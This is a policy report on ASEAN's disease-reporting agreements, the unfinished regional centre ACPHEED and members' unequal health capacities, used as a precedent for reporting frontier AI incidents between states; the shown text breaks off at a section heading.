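# ASEAN's health security cooperation as a precedent for reporting frontier AI incidents across member states

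## Background: ASEAN, disease reporting and AI incident reporting

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) is an organisation of eleven states. Since the 2003 epidemic of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), it has built channels for sharing disease data and responding to outbreaks together. Its members range from Singapore, one of the richest countries in the world, to Myanmar and Timor-Leste, and their laboratories and trained staff differ as widely as their incomes. Governments now face the question of whether states with such unequal capacity can report artificial intelligence (AI) incidents to one another, since a fault in a widely used AI system can do harm in several countries at once, and some of them may lack the means to notice. ASEAN's two decades of health cooperation offer evidence on this question, though only about one kind of bloc and one kind of threat.

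### How ASEAN works

Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand founded ASEAN on 8 August 1967 by signing a declaration in Bangkok. Brunei joined in 1984, Vietnam in 1995, Laos and Myanmar in 1997 and Cambodia in 1999. Timor-Leste became the eleventh member on 26 October 2025. Together the members have about 684 million people and an economy of about $3.8 trillion (US Congressional Research Service, *The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN)*, 2026). In the statement from their May 2026 summit, the leaders acknowledged the gaps among members by singling out Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar, Vietnam and Timor-Leste for targeted capacity building (ASEAN, 2026).

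The *Charter of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations* (2007) commits members not to interfere in one another's internal affairs and to take decisions by consultation and consensus. In practice, one government can block a proposal. If consensus fails, the heads of government, meeting as the ASEAN Summit, may choose another way to settle the matter. Serious breaches of the Charter also go to the Summit, where the offending state has a seat, and the Charter lists no penalties. A formula called "ASEAN Minus X" lets some members go ahead while others wait, but only for economic commitments and only if all members first agree to use it.

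ASEAN's central institutions are weak by design. The Secretary-General, who heads a small Secretariat in Jakarta, monitors how far members have carried out their agreements and reports to the Summit once a year, but cannot give members orders. Members fund the Secretariat in equal shares, so Laos owes as much as Singapore. This probably keeps the budget close to what the poorest governments will accept. The chair rotates among the members each year in alphabetical order.

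Much of the work therefore relies on declarations, which state commitments without legal force, and on lead countries, which run projects on behalf of the other members. ASEAN also concludes treaties. Its ministers signed a Digital Economy Framework Agreement on 14 November 2026, and the Secretariat expects it to enter into force in early 2027, according to Xinhua's *49th ASEAN Summit kicks off in Philippines* (2026). Health cooperation has mostly proceeded without treaties, starting with a declaration that the health ministers signed in Manila in 1980.

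According to the Congressional Research Service, defenders of this style credit it with keeping governments involved when their interests diverge. Critics complain that it is slow. In a 2026 poll of 2,008 people across the region, 34.7 per cent named slowness and ineffectiveness as their main concern about the bloc, The Nation reported in *ASEAN criticised as too slow in Thai-Cambodia border crisis*. The respondents worked in universities, business, government and regional organisations, so the figure reflects professional more than public opinion. *ASEAN in 2026*, published by the Singapore-based site Fulcrum, also counts consensus and the rotating chair among the limits on what ASEAN can do.

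### The five steps of disease reporting

Disease reporting has five steps: detect, classify, notify, share and respond. Suppose several people in a border district fall ill with severe pneumonia and the usual tests come back negative. A clinic or laboratory has to detect the cluster, which means noticing that the illness is unusual. Officials then classify it by comparing the patients with a case definition (the agreed criteria for whether an event counts) and judging whether it is serious enough to pass on. If it is, the government notifies an outside body, usually the World Health Organization (WHO). WHO or the government shares the information with other states, which respond, perhaps by testing travellers or closing a market.

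Each step in disease reporting depends on the one before it. A district without a laboratory may be unable to classify what its doctors have seen, and a ministry cannot notify WHO of a cluster that no clinic has reported. A government may also have the information it needs and choose not to report it, which other countries would find hard to tell apart from an inability to report.

Health ministries send both routine case counts and alerts along this chain, and a country can be good at the counts but bad at the alerts. Routine case counts are regular totals, such as the number of dengue cases in each province each week. People use them to follow trends, so the definitions need to stay fixed and most of the clinics expected to report need to do so. An alert concerns a single unusual event. Speed matters more than precision for an alert, and an official may have to send it before any laboratory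 has identified the cause.

### The International Health Regulations

The International Health Regulations (IHR) are the binding global rules on health alerts. The current text accompanies WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024). Every state must keep a national focal point, an office that WHO can reach at any hour. The focal point sends urgent messages to WHO and exchanges information with ministries, hospitals and other services at home. It does not always decide what to send. In Britain, for example, the office seeks the health ministry's approval before it tells WHO about a confirmed case of a listed disease (*International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*).

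To decide whether an event calls for notification, officials use a flow chart in Annex 2 of the IHR, known as the decision instrument. Four diseases bypass its questions: even a single case of smallpox, wild-type polio, SARS or a new subtype of human influenza goes straight to WHO. For cholera, Ebola and several other diseases, and for any event of possible international concern whose cause is unknown, officials ask four questions:

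1. Is the impact on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Could it well spread to other countries?
4. Is it likely to lead to restrictions on travel or trade?

A state must notify if it answers yes to two of the questions. For the pneumonia cluster in the border district, one yes is that the event is unusual, because nobody knows the cause. Another may be that its impact is serious. Under the instrument, officials should call the impact serious if the country needs outside help to investigate, and the non-binding examples include a shortage of laboratories or epidemiologists. Weak capacity is therefore a reason to report, although somebody has to notice the cluster first.

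The duty also covers events that have not yet made anyone ill. The IHR define an event as a manifestation of disease "or an occurrence that creates a potential for disease", so a laboratory leak could qualify before the first infection.

A state must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event. Annex 1 requires states to build the capacity to assess urgent reports within 48 hours, but Article 6, which contains the duty to notify, sets no deadline for the assessment. In an April 2023 compilation of proposed amendments, Malaysia and Russia proposed adding a 48-hour deadline to Article 6, and India, New Zealand and the United States proposed a close variant (WHO, 2023). The final text included neither version, so a government that is slow to assess an event can notify WHO very late without missing the 24-hour limit.

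WHO may consider reports from sources other than the government concerned, such as news stories, and must then ask that government to verify them. The government has 24 hours to reply and share what information it has. A state that finds an imported case must also, as far as practicable, tell WHO within 24 hours, so a traveller who falls ill in Bangkok may reveal an outbreak that another government has not disclosed.

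When a government notifies WHO of a disease outbreak, its neighbours may know nothing about it at first. WHO passes on in confidence what other states need to respond, but it generally withholds what the government reported until one of several conditions is met, such as WHO declaring an international emergency, confirming that the disease has crossed borders, or finding evidence that the affected state cannot contain it. Article 57 of the IHR allows states to make their own arrangements for the "direct and rapid exchange" of health information across a shared border, and ASEAN's channels can give neighbours this information before WHO releases it.

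The IHR provide no sanctions for a state that hides an outbreak. Arbitration binds only governments that have agreed to it. The 2024 amendments created a committee of all the parties to help states carry out the rules, and it must work in a "non-adversarial, non-punitive" manner. However, if a state turns down WHO's offer of help and the danger is great enough, WHO can tell other governments what it knows.

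The 2024 amendments strengthened that last power by changing "may" to "should". They made the same change for events below the notification threshold, so governments should now keep WHO advised about those too. They also added unexplained clusters of severe respiratory disease to the events that officials must assess using the four questions, and required each state to name a national authority to coordinate its work under the IHR. WHO's highest level of alert is now the "pandemic emergency".

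The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025 and by early 2026 bound 184 of the 197 parties, according to Shideed and Barragán Montes in *Update from the World Health Organization*. The Philippines, ASEAN's chair for 2026, was among the nine states still on the previous version, while the other ten ASEAN members have the new text. Both versions include the focal points, the four questions and the 24-hour duty, which predate 2024 and apply to all eleven members.

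### ASEAN's health bodies

ASEAN's health bodies operate alongside the IHR and do not replace any duty to WHO. Most of the bodies in the table appear in *Malaysia's Health Leadership in ASEAN* (Bohari, 2026).

| Body | What it does |
|---|---|
| ASEAN Health Ministers Meeting | Sets the bloc's health policy; first met in 1980 |
| Senior Officials Meeting on Health Development | Steers the work programmes for the ministers; Malaysia chairs it for 2025–2026 |
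| ASEAN Health Cluster 2 | Handles surveillance, preparedness and emergencies; one of four clusters that ASEAN set up in 2016 |
| EOC Network | Links the members' health emergency operations centres, with Malaysia in the lead |
| ASEAN Biological Threats Surveillance Centre (ABVC, from its earlier name, the ASEAN BioDiaspora Virtual Centre) | Sends members regular risk reports, with Indonesia in the lead |
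| ASEAN Centre for Public Health Emergencies and Emerging Diseases (ACPHEED) | Is meant to pool expertise on outbreaks; Vietnam, Indonesia and Thailand share it |
| ASEAN Public Health Emergency Coordination System (APHECS) | Gives members a non-binding framework for coordinating preparedness and response |

Bohari, a Malaysian health official who chairs the senior officials' meeting, calls the EOC Network a "robust regional infrastructure" for disease control. Malaysia leads the network, so this is an assessment of its own project, and the article gives no figures on how quickly or fully members report through it.

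### AI incidents, near misses and frontier AI

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm. A near miss is an event in which it could have done so but did not. When a hospital's AI system recommends ten times the right dose, the event is an incident if the patient falls ill and a near miss if a nurse spots the error in time. These terms follow *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy states. The paper's draft definition of an incident covers injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights and other legal protections, and harm to property, communities or the environment. The AI system may lead to the harm directly or indirectly, through malfunction or misuse. Near misses fall under the broader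 term "AI hazard", which means anything that could plausibly lead to an incident.

The definition is very broad, covering both a breach of copyright in training a model and an AI-caused power cut. Perset and Aranda add a narrower class of serious incidents, which includes deaths and irreversible disruption of infrastructure, but they accept that each jurisdiction may set its own threshold, and legal thresholds do vary. AI regulators have no common test like the four questions that health officials in all eleven ASEAN states work through.

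Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems built on them. A model that qualifies one year may not qualify the next. The companies that matter for reporting are developers, which build the models, and deployers, which use them in products or services, often in another country.

The five steps also apply to AI, but different people carry them out. A sick patient goes to a clinic near home, whereas the first sign of an AI fault may be in a developer's logs on another continent, or may reach a user who doesn't know AI was involved. The country that suffers the harm may therefore struggle to detect it. Classification means deciding whether the AI system contributed to the harm and how serious the harm was. Notification usually begins with a company, which reports to a regulator if the law requires it. The IHR oblige governments to pass on reports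 of disease, but no global treaty does the same for AI incidents.

The regulators would then have to share the information, or the computer emergency response teams (CERTs) that already circulate warnings about cyberattacks would. ASEAN also handles health and AI in different parts of the organisation. The January 2026 reprint of its Charter (ASEAN, 2007) places the health ministers in the Socio-Cultural Community and the digital ministers, who have led much of ASEAN's work on AI, in the Economic Community. Officials who know how to run an outbreak alert may therefore have little contact with those who would handle an AI alert.

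Disease outbreaks and AI incidents differ most in the response. Each government has to contain an outbreak within its own territory, whereas a developer that runs a model on its own servers can correct or withdraw it everywhere within hours. A government that doesn't control the model can block the service or tell local deployers to stop using it. If the developer has released the model for anyone to download, nobody can recall the copies.

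## What ASEAN's health agreements require, and the centre meant to carry them out

ASEAN's members have two main texts on handling the next pandemic together: the Strategic Framework for Public Health Emergencies, from November 2020, and a later framework for the ASEAN Public Health Emergency Coordination System (APHECS). Both assign much of the work to a regional disease centre, ACPHEED. ASEAN decides by consensus, so the wording of these texts is a fair guide to what its most reluctant governments would accept on disease, and a starting point for guessing what they might accept on AI incidents. In September 2026, almost six years after the leaders agreed to create the centre, the members had still not concluded the agreement that would establish it, although it had an office in Bangkok, three host countries and a large pledge from Japan.

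### The Strategic Framework of 2020

COVID-19 prompted both texts. At a special summit on 14 April 2020, ASEAN's leaders promised a "timely and transparent" exchange of information about the outbreak and agreed to consider a common operating procedure for public health emergencies, according to the preamble to APHECS. The Strategic Framework followed on 10 November. It gives ACPHEED six roles, which *Strengthening Virology Research in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations* (Miranda, Wiyono and colleagues, 2021) summarises. The centre would help members with joint surveillance and laboratory work, receive the first reports of emergencies from anywhere in the region, and coordinate with the ASEAN Secretariat and other bodies. It would also store information on international emergencies, prepare periodic reports, and do research on prevention and response.

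Receiving the first reports matters most for early warning. Miranda and colleagues mention no power for the centre to demand a report, and they describe it mainly as a facilitator that acts when members ask it to. Once WHO declared a public health emergency of international concern, a formal global alarm, the centre would become more active, working with WHO and coordinating the region's response through the Secretariat. By then, every health ministry in Southeast Asia would already know about the outbreak. The centre would therefore play a smaller role in the early days of an outbreak than in the later response.

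### What APHECS asks of members

The APHECS text is titled "Framework Agreement", but its second section states that it is "not intended to provide any legally binding obligations". ASEAN developed it under a programme with the US Agency for International Development. It is undated but probably predates the 2024 amendments to the IHR, because it mentions efforts to amend them as still under way. Its first principle is respect for sovereignty, and its second makes all activities subject to national law. A member with strict rules on official secrets or patient records could therefore withhold data without departing from the text.

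The five steps of disease reporting help explain the rest. In the earlier example of unexplained pneumonia in a border district, the state where the cluster occurs is responsible for detecting it. Members undertake to keep national early-warning systems, assess risks regularly and strengthen their surveillance, including the genetic sequencing of viruses and the monitoring of livestock and wildlife. The text sets no minimum for laboratories or staff, so a country that cannot detect the cluster today has no specific standard or deadline to meet.

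Members classify each hazard by risk level, using "agreed criteria", so that other governments can set their alert levels to match. The text does not include those criteria, but it defines a public health emergency as an illness, or the imminent threat of one, that poses a substantial risk by causing a significant number of deaths or lasting disability. It gives no figure for "significant", so officials could reasonably disagree about whether several pneumonia cases, with no deaths so far, meet the definition.

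The firmest commitment is that each national focal point "will communicate the identified health hazard to the ACPHEED and WHO". A separate operating procedure would explain how to contact ACPHEED. Governments must already alert WHO to any serious event, so copying in the centre would take little extra work. However, the clause sets no deadline, and a state that never notifies ACPHEED breaks no rule, whereas a late alert to WHO breaches the IHR.

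Members kept more discretion over sharing. They will exchange information on hazards that cross borders "through appropriate arrangements", but reporting real-time data to ACPHEED and WHO is voluntary. A neighbouring country would need such data to know how many patients there were this morning and in which villages. If the affected government reports a possible emergency, ACPHEED informs the other members. The procedure starts with that report because APHECS does not give ACPHEED a power like WHO's to follow up news stories.

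Help arrives only if the affected state requests it or consents to it, a condition that appears several times in the text. On its own initiative, ACPHEED may only send that state a list of available supplies and experts. The state then decides what to accept, directs any foreign team on its territory, and undertakes to protect the team's staff and equipment.

No government has to contribute anything to the list. Members "voluntarily allocate" stockpiles, experts, laboratory support and other assets, tell one another and ACPHEED what they have set aside, and update the entries as they see fit. The section on money gives ACPHEED the task of examining "appropriate financial mechanisms" and names two possible sources, WHO's emergency fund and the fund that ASEAN set up for COVID-19.

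Members accepted the firmest wording where they already had a duty or where complying took little effort, as with the extra copy of an alert to WHO. They kept their discretion over live data, supplies and the presence of foreigners. A second weakness, which has proved just as important, is that nearly every operational clause gives a job to ACPHEED, a centre the text describes as "at the final stages of establishment". Even the parts of the system on preventing outbreaks would have to wait until the centre existed.

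### Three hosts and a Japanese pledge

ASEAN's leaders agreed to establish ACPHEED at their summit in November 2020. Indonesia, Thailand and Vietnam all bid to host it, and Miranda and colleagues described the contest as still open in September 2021. In May 2022 the health ministers divided the centre among the three countries. According to Thailand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Thailand advocates for the conclusion of the Establishment Agreement* (2025), Thailand hosts the response work and the secretariat, Indonesia hosts detection and Vietnam hosts prevention. *Bridging Borders for Health*, a journal article, instead places detection in Vietnam, response in Indonesia and risk management in Thailand. The Thai ministry is the better authority because it took part in the negotiations.

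The ministers probably split the centre because ASEAN decides by consensus, so any of the three bidders could have blocked a rival. The split let them agree but made the centre harder to run. In an outbreak, officials in Indonesia would assess the danger and officials in Thailand would organise the response, so the centre would have to pass the case between countries when speed mattered most.

At first the project moved quickly. The secretariat's office in Bangkok opened in August 2022, and the official launch was due that November (Japan-ASEAN Integration Fund, *ASEAN Opens Secretariat for Medical Emergencies in Thailand*, 2022). ASEAN planned a meeting in Luang Prabang, Laos, to choose a secretary-general and a staff of specialists from all ten of its members at the time.

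Most of the money publicly promised for the centre comes from outside the region. The Japan-ASEAN Integration Fund, which had supported a feasibility study in 2020, put Japan's donation at $50 million. Australia also promised to help. Thailand and the other members would pay up to $5 million a year towards operations. If that is their combined total, Japan's donation equals at least ten years of their contributions. Japan reaffirmed the $50 million in April 2023, according to *Bridging Borders for Health*, and its aid agency has since helped set up the centre.

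This arrangement suits the poorer members, who get a regional centre while paying little of its cost. It also makes the centre financially dependent on governments outside ASEAN. Miyano, Nozaki and colleagues (2026), in *Regional health security architecture in ASEAN countries*, call sustainable financing "paramount" because ASEAN itself has little authority over budgets. They also recommend a larger role for Japan. Their article appeared in the journal of a Japanese national health institute, so that recommendation is not disinterested, but the point about budgets holds whoever the donor is.

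### The unsigned agreement

The members need to sign an Establishment Agreement to turn the interim offices into a permanent body. They had not signed one by November 2022, the planned launch date. At a meeting of the three hosts in Malaysia in July 2025, a Thai diplomat urged the others to finish the agreement quickly so that governments could sign it at the October 2025 summit, according to Thailand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The governments did not sign it then either, and at their May 2026 summit the leaders still "looked forward to" the centre's establishment, according to ASEAN's statement.

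Official descriptions have sometimes overstated the progress of ASEAN bodies. In May 2025 Malaysia's health minister, Dzulkefly Ahmad, told WHO's annual assembly that ASEAN had made significant strides through bodies that included ACPHEED, according to The Star's *Asean to strengthen health security post-pandemic* (2025). A listener could easily have concluded that the centre was already open. When an official speech lists an ASEAN body, it is worth checking whether the members have signed and ratified its agreement and staffed it.

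ASEAN's health ministers met in Kuala Lumpur in September 2026. Malaysia's health ministry had named getting ACPHEED into operation as a priority for the week, according to Bernama's *ASEAN To Launch Strategic Health Agenda 2026-2030 At 17th AHMM* (2026). On 9 September the ministers held a closed session to address the delay in concluding the agreement and to reaffirm their political commitment to the centre, according to *ឯកឧត្តមសាស្ត្រាចារ្យ ឈាង រ៉ា* (2026) from AKP, Cambodia's state news agency. The next day Dzulkefly, who chaired the meeting, reviewed its achievements in a speech. The text, in Bernama's *Opening Ceremony of the 17th ASEAN Health Ministers' Meeting (AHMM17)* (2026), covers medical devices, lung health and rare diseases but does not mention ACPHEED. The omission is weak evidence by itself because the speech dealt mostly with technical sessions and diplomatic meetings,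 but Dzulkefly would probably have mentioned a signing or a firm date for one.

Because the session was closed, the reason for the delay is not public, but two ministers' remarks that week suggest that governments disagree about what the centre is for. Cambodia's minister, Chheang Ra, wanted it to concentrate on a few core tasks (tracking infectious disease, early warning, sharing information and training), given that three countries already share its functions. According to AKP, he also asked that the centre respect national sovereignty and strengthen members' own health systems without replacing them. A day later, Singapore's minister called for a regional plan for making vaccines, covering which products and how much capacity ASEAN needs, and suggested that ACPHEED could take this on as well (Ong, 2026, *Speech by Mr Ong Ye Kung, Minister for Health*).

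Both ideas are defensible. Adding vaccine planning would address a gap and give Singapore and other members with drug industries a stronger interest in the centre. But each new task is one more thing eleven governments have to agree on. Miyano and colleagues are closer to Cambodia's position, recommending that surveillance begin with a defined scope and expand in phases.

The centre also remains loosely tied to APHECS, although on paper APHECS puts ACPHEED at the core of its system. AKP reported that Cambodia asked for continued support for ACPHEED's operations, and for stronger links between the centre and APHECS, at the first meeting of ASEAN and American health ministers on 11 September.

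### What the Phuket workshop found missing

*First time in ASEAN! OICDDC Unites All ACPHEED Pillars* (2026), an announcement from Thailand's Department of Disease Control, is the frankest official account of how the interim centre works. It covers a workshop that Thai officials organised with the American and British public health agencies in Phuket on 19–21 May 2026. Staff from all three host countries attended, along with the ASEAN Secretariat, the EOC Network and the ABVC. The announcement is celebratory in tone but lists serious problems. Suchada Jiamsiri, who directs the department's international office, said that the Establishment Agreement was still "in the signing process". Running the centre from three countries had also left it with gaps in daily coordination, no shared data platforms and "ambiguous activation triggers" for cross-border emergencies.

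An activation trigger is the agreed point at which the centre starts responding to an outbreak, which might be a number of cases, a risk level or a request from a government. Without one, officials in Bangkok who hear about the pneumonia cluster have to decide for themselves whether to act, and may decide differently from their colleagues in Indonesia. The risk criteria that APHECS mentions but does not set out would help to define a trigger. Disagreement is more likely because the three offices have no shared platform and may be looking at different figures.

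The participants approved a three-year plan that they could start without waiting for signatures. The centre's three parts will meet every quarter. They will build a shared store of data so that each office sees the same information in real time. They will also agree on clear triggers, write a model agreement for transferring specimens between countries, and draw up a regional approach to false information during outbreaks. The organisers intend to connect existing systems where they can rather than build new ones.

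Suchada called the workshop "proof" that ASEAN can build operational readiness before it completes the legal work. That overstates the result, because in May 2026 the participants had only a plan. A fair test would be whether alerts move faster between the three hosts in 2027 than they did before. The list of faults is more credible than Suchada's claim, because Thailand hosts the secretariat and had good reason to make the arrangement look good. But the list covers only the centre's internal workings. Under APHECS, governments also remain free to keep information off a shared platform.

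### Disease centres in Europe, Africa and the Gulf

Officials from ten ASEAN member states, looking for a model abroad, spent three days at the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control in September 2025 and asked about governance, surveillance, staffing and resource management (ECDC, 2025). Miyano and colleagues compared the European centre with its African and Gulf counterparts, drawing on consultations in Indonesia in 2024 and Sweden in 2025.

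The European centre, ECDC, is the hardest of them for ASEAN to copy. It is an agency of the European Union, which passes laws that bind its members and funds its agencies from a common budget. EU law obliges national authorities to post an alert on a shared early-warning system when a serious health threat crosses borders. ASEAN passes no such laws, so if it set up a centre organised like ECDC, member states would not have the legal duty to report that brings ECDC its information.

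Africa offers a closer parallel, because the African Union has 55 members with very unequal health systems. Its disease agency, Africa CDC, is an autonomous institution of the Union, according to allAfrica, and works through regional coordinating centres. Miranda and colleagues note that the Union set it up in 2017, after the 2014 Ebola outbreak. Africa CDC can also declare a public health emergency for the continent without waiting for WHO. Two alarms for one outbreak may duplicate effort and confuse governments, but this power gives the region a way to act early, which ASEAN's Strategic Framework lacks.

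ASEAN may find the African approach to deadlines easier to borrow. At a meeting in Abuja in December 2025, West African members pushed for faster adoption of the 7-1-7 target, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2025). The target is to detect an outbreak within seven days, notify the authorities within one day, and begin the response within seven more. It is a benchmark with no penalty, but officials can use it to work out afterwards which step was late and by how much. APHECS sets no such time limits, so officials can't use it to tell a slow report from a prompt one. ASEAN could adopt a similar target by consensus, without a treaty.

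The Gulf centre operates through what Miyano and colleagues call Permanent Communication Networks, under a mix of central and national control. ASEAN already has comparable networks, including the EOC Network. But the Gulf states are few and mostly rich, so their experience provides little evidence about whether such a network can support members that lack laboratories.

| Centre | Setting | How it is organised | Rule or target on early reports |
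|---|---|---|---|
| ECDC | European Union, which makes binding law | One specialised agency | Legal duty to post alerts on serious cross-border threats |
| Africa CDC | African Union, as an autonomous institution | Regional coordinating centres | 7-1-7 target, including notification within one day |
| Gulf CDC | Gulf states | Permanent Communication Networks | Not a feature of the comparison by Miyano and colleagues |
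| ACPHEED | ASEAN, which makes no binding law of its own | Three host countries | Non-binding commitment to inform the centre, with no deadline |

### ASEAN's other centres, and what explains the delay

One explanation for ACPHEED's troubles is that ASEAN has no binding health law, so nothing obliges its members to finish the centre. Miyano and colleagues suggest this by listing the bloc's "nonlegislative" nature among the centre's particular challenges, along with the split between three hosts. This explanation can be tested against ASEAN's record in other fields.

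The members do have binding law for disasters such as typhoons and earthquakes. They signed the ASEAN Agreement on Disaster Management and Emergency Response in 2005, and the AHA Centre in Jakarta coordinates relief under it. *Highlights from Science Policy Interface sessions at the One Health Congress 2020* dates the centre to 2011. It also summarises a talk in which Chee Kheong Chong of Malaysia's health ministry pointed out that ASEAN had not set up a regional response for health events other than natural disasters.

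APHECS was evidently designed with the disaster system in mind. It uses the same vocabulary of standby arrangements and joint emergency response, and suggests drawing on the disaster system's logistics network for medical supplies, but it isn't legally binding. This is a little surprising, because the disaster agreement, which governments had already signed, is binding and still leaves them in control of their own territory, since it also makes outside help depend on the affected state's consent. The most likely explanation is that governments are warier of sharing information about outbreaks. They can't hide a typhoon and lose little by reporting one, whereas an outbreak can stay out of sight for weeks, and news of it may drive away tourists and close export markets.

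The animal health centre took 18 years to open, which shows how long a binding agreement can take. Work began in 2007, all the members approved an Establishment Agreement in 2016, and the centre opened in Malaysia on 19 November 2025, according to Bernama's *ACCAHZ Launched To Strengthen Regional Animal Disease Control* (2025). All ten states that were members before Timor-Leste joined have ratified the agreement. The centre deals with diseases that pass between animals and people, so its work overlaps with ACPHEED's. A senior Malaysian official said that the centre's status as a legal entity would strengthen its work with bodies such as the World Organisation for Animal Health.

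Two ASEAN environmental centres have faced similar delays. Members signed the agreement for a climate change centre in August 2023, The Star reported in *Asean countries agree to advance cooperation on climate change* (2023). ASEAN recorded that in May 2026 its leaders were still looking forward to that centre's opening in Brunei. They were also still looking forward to the entry into force of the agreement establishing a smoke haze centre in Indonesia, even though a binding treaty provides for that centre.

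| Centre | Legal steps | Position |
|---|---|---|
| AHA Centre (disasters) | Binding agreement signed in 2005 | Established in 2011 |
| Animal health centre | Begun in 2007; agreement in 2016; ten ratifications | Opened in November 2025 |
| Climate change centre | Agreement signed in August 2023 | Not yet operating in May 2026 |
| Haze control centre | Binding haze treaty; centre not yet in force in May 2026 | Not yet fully operating in May 2026 |
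| ACPHEED | Leaders' decision in November 2020; agreement not concluded by September 2026 | Interim offices only |

ACPHEED is not unusually slow by these standards. It has taken about as long as the disaster centre took from the signing of its treaty, and a third as long as the animal health centre. The other two were slow even with a legal basis. Members took nine years to reach an agreement on animal health and another nine to set up the centre. The lack of a general health treaty therefore does not explain the delay well. The need for consensus among all members, ratification in each capital, money and a choice of host slows every ASEAN centre, whatever its legal basis. *What Can We Learn From Others to Develop a Regional Centre*, a commentary written as the pandemic entered its third year, likewise attributed the slow progress on a regional disease centre to many factors.

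The missing signature has a narrower effect. It leaves the centre as an interim office without independent legal standing, which makes it harder to employ its own permanent staff, hold funds or conclude agreements with WHO. Thailand's Department of Disease Control quoted Suchada as saying that signing would take ACPHEED out of "waiting mode", which suggests that the centre's own officials see its interim status as a limitation.

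The Bangkok office opened, delegates studied the European centre, and the EOC Network and the ABVC operated without waiting for ACPHEED. This supports defenders of ASEAN's informal style, who argue that the work went on regardless. But the Phuket workshop weakens their argument. The three hosts agreed there to arrange quarterly meetings and a rule about when to call a meeting. Neither step required a treaty, so they could have arranged both at any time since May 2022, four years earlier.

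## How unequal the members' health capacities are

APHECS sets no minimum for laboratories or staff, so a government's ability to report depends on the capacity it has built itself. In 2020 Singapore's GDP per head was about $59,800, roughly 41 times Myanmar's, according to figures in *What Can We Learn From Others to Develop a Regional Centre*. Cambodia spent a larger share of national income on health in 2019 than Singapore did, 7 per cent compared with 4.1 per cent, but at 2020 incomes those shares come to about $110 a person in Cambodia and $2,450 in Singapore. The same calculation gives less than $70 a person in both Laos and Myanmar.

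The table sets these figures beside health capacity scores from 0 to 100. Most of the scores are governments' own assessments, taken from Xiao, Khut and colleagues (2025), *Progress on International Health Regulations (2005) core capacities in WHO's Western Pacific Region*, for 2023 and from WHO's *SPAR* (2024) for 2024. The last column comes from the Global Health Security (GHS) Index, in which outside researchers compare countries' preparedness. Dashes mark gaps in the comparison, not a government's failure to report.

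| Member | GDP per head, 2020 | Health spending, % of GDP, 2019 | Overall self-assessment | Surveillance, 2024 | Laboratories, 2024 | Emergency management, 2024 | GHS Index, detection, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | $59,798 | 4.1 | 94 (2023) | – | – | – | – |
| Brunei | $27,443 | 2.2 | 71 (2023) | – | – | – | – |
| Malaysia | $10,412 | 3.8 | 89 (2023) | – | – | – | – |
| Thailand | $7,187 | 3.8 | 89 (2024) | 100 | 84 | 100 | 91.5 |
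| Indonesia | $3,870 | 2.9 | – | – | – | – | 55.4 |
| Philippines | $3,299 | 4.1 | 62 (2024) | 60 | 60 | 73 | – |
| Vietnam | $2,786 | 5.2 | 54 (2023) | – | – | – | – |
| Laos | $2,630 | 2.6 | 55 (2024) | 80 | 64 | 73 | – |
| Cambodia | $1,544 | 7.0 | 68 (2023) | – | – | – | – |
| Myanmar | $1,468 | 4.7 | – | – | – | – | 46.8 |
| Timor-Leste | – | – | 51 (2024) | 60 | 68 | 80 | – |

WHO's website shows the 2024 scores beside category names that seem to come from an older version of the assessment form. The table therefore matches scores to categories by number, using the list in the form's second edition.

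The most serious gaps in the evidence concern Myanmar and Timor-Leste. Older comparisons of the bloc leave out Timor-Leste, its newest member, but the evidence on the country's health system is recent. A team of 22 international experts evaluated it in November 2024, according to WHO's *Timor-Leste successfully concludes second Joint External Evaluation of health security systems* (2024). Economic figures exist for Myanmar, but the evidence on its health capacity is old. WHO's external evaluation of the country dates from May 2017. The GHS Index's *Myanmar country score justification summary* cites that evaluation and a national plan from 2018, which its researchers consulted in July 2020. The army seized power in February 2021, so the health system that Myanmar's score describes has probably changed since then.

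### How the scores are made

The IHR require every state to assess itself each year. Officials rate 15 capacities, such as surveillance, laboratories and financing, on a scale from level 1 (little or no capacity) to level 5 (advanced and sustained), and WHO's method converts the levels into percentages. These self-assessments are the most regular measure of capacity and cover nearly every country. But officials are rating their own work, and Xiao and colleagues, who work for WHO, accept that the results may overstate or understate real capacity.

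Some of the scores may not reflect actual capacity. Vietnam's overall score fell from 64 in 2021 to 52 in 2022, more likely because of stricter marking than because the country lost a fifth of its capacity in a year. Timor-Leste rates its laboratories at 68, above the 60 that WHO lists for the Philippines. But Fulcrum's *Is ASEAN Prepared for Future Pandemics?* reports that Timor-Leste was the only one of the eleven states that did not beat the global average for detection and reporting on the 2021 GHS Index. Timor-Leste may have improved since then, or its officials may mark more generously, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

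In a joint external evaluation, a government volunteers to have a team of foreign experts review the country together with national officials. Vietnam and its evaluators spent a week in July 2025 on discussions and site visits covering 19 technical areas and then agreed on the scores, according to WHO's *Joint external evaluation of the International Health Regulations (2005) core capacities of Viet Nam*. The results are more specific than the self-assessments. WHO gave Malaysia, for example, five out of five for moving specimens to a laboratory but only three for its national diagnostic network and three for verifying and investigating events, which shows that its difficulty lies in what happens after the specimen arrives.

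These evaluations are infrequent, however. Laos had its first in 2017 and its second in March 2025, according to WHO. The host country also has to agree to the scores, which gives it some room to negotiate.

GHS Index researchers answer a fixed list of questions from public documents, so they need no government's cooperation and their answers are easy to check. One question is whether a country's laboratories can test for a set of priority drug-resistant germs. A country gets two points if they can test for all of them, one for some and none otherwise. Myanmar received one. However, a published plan earns credit whether or not anyone can carry it out. In the 2021 edition, the GHS Index's *Thailand* and *Myanmar* summaries both give the full 100 points for complying with IHR reporting rules and reducing disaster risk, but Thailand scored 91.5 for detection and Myanmar scored 46.8. A state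 can meet the formal requirements for reporting and still miss many of the events it is supposed to report.

The Index and the external evaluations broadly agree. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* reports a correlation of 0.82 between them, where 1 would be a perfect match. Their agreement is less reassuring than it looks because the Index uses the evaluations as evidence, as the Myanmar file shows.

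### Why a state with more outbreaks may report fewer

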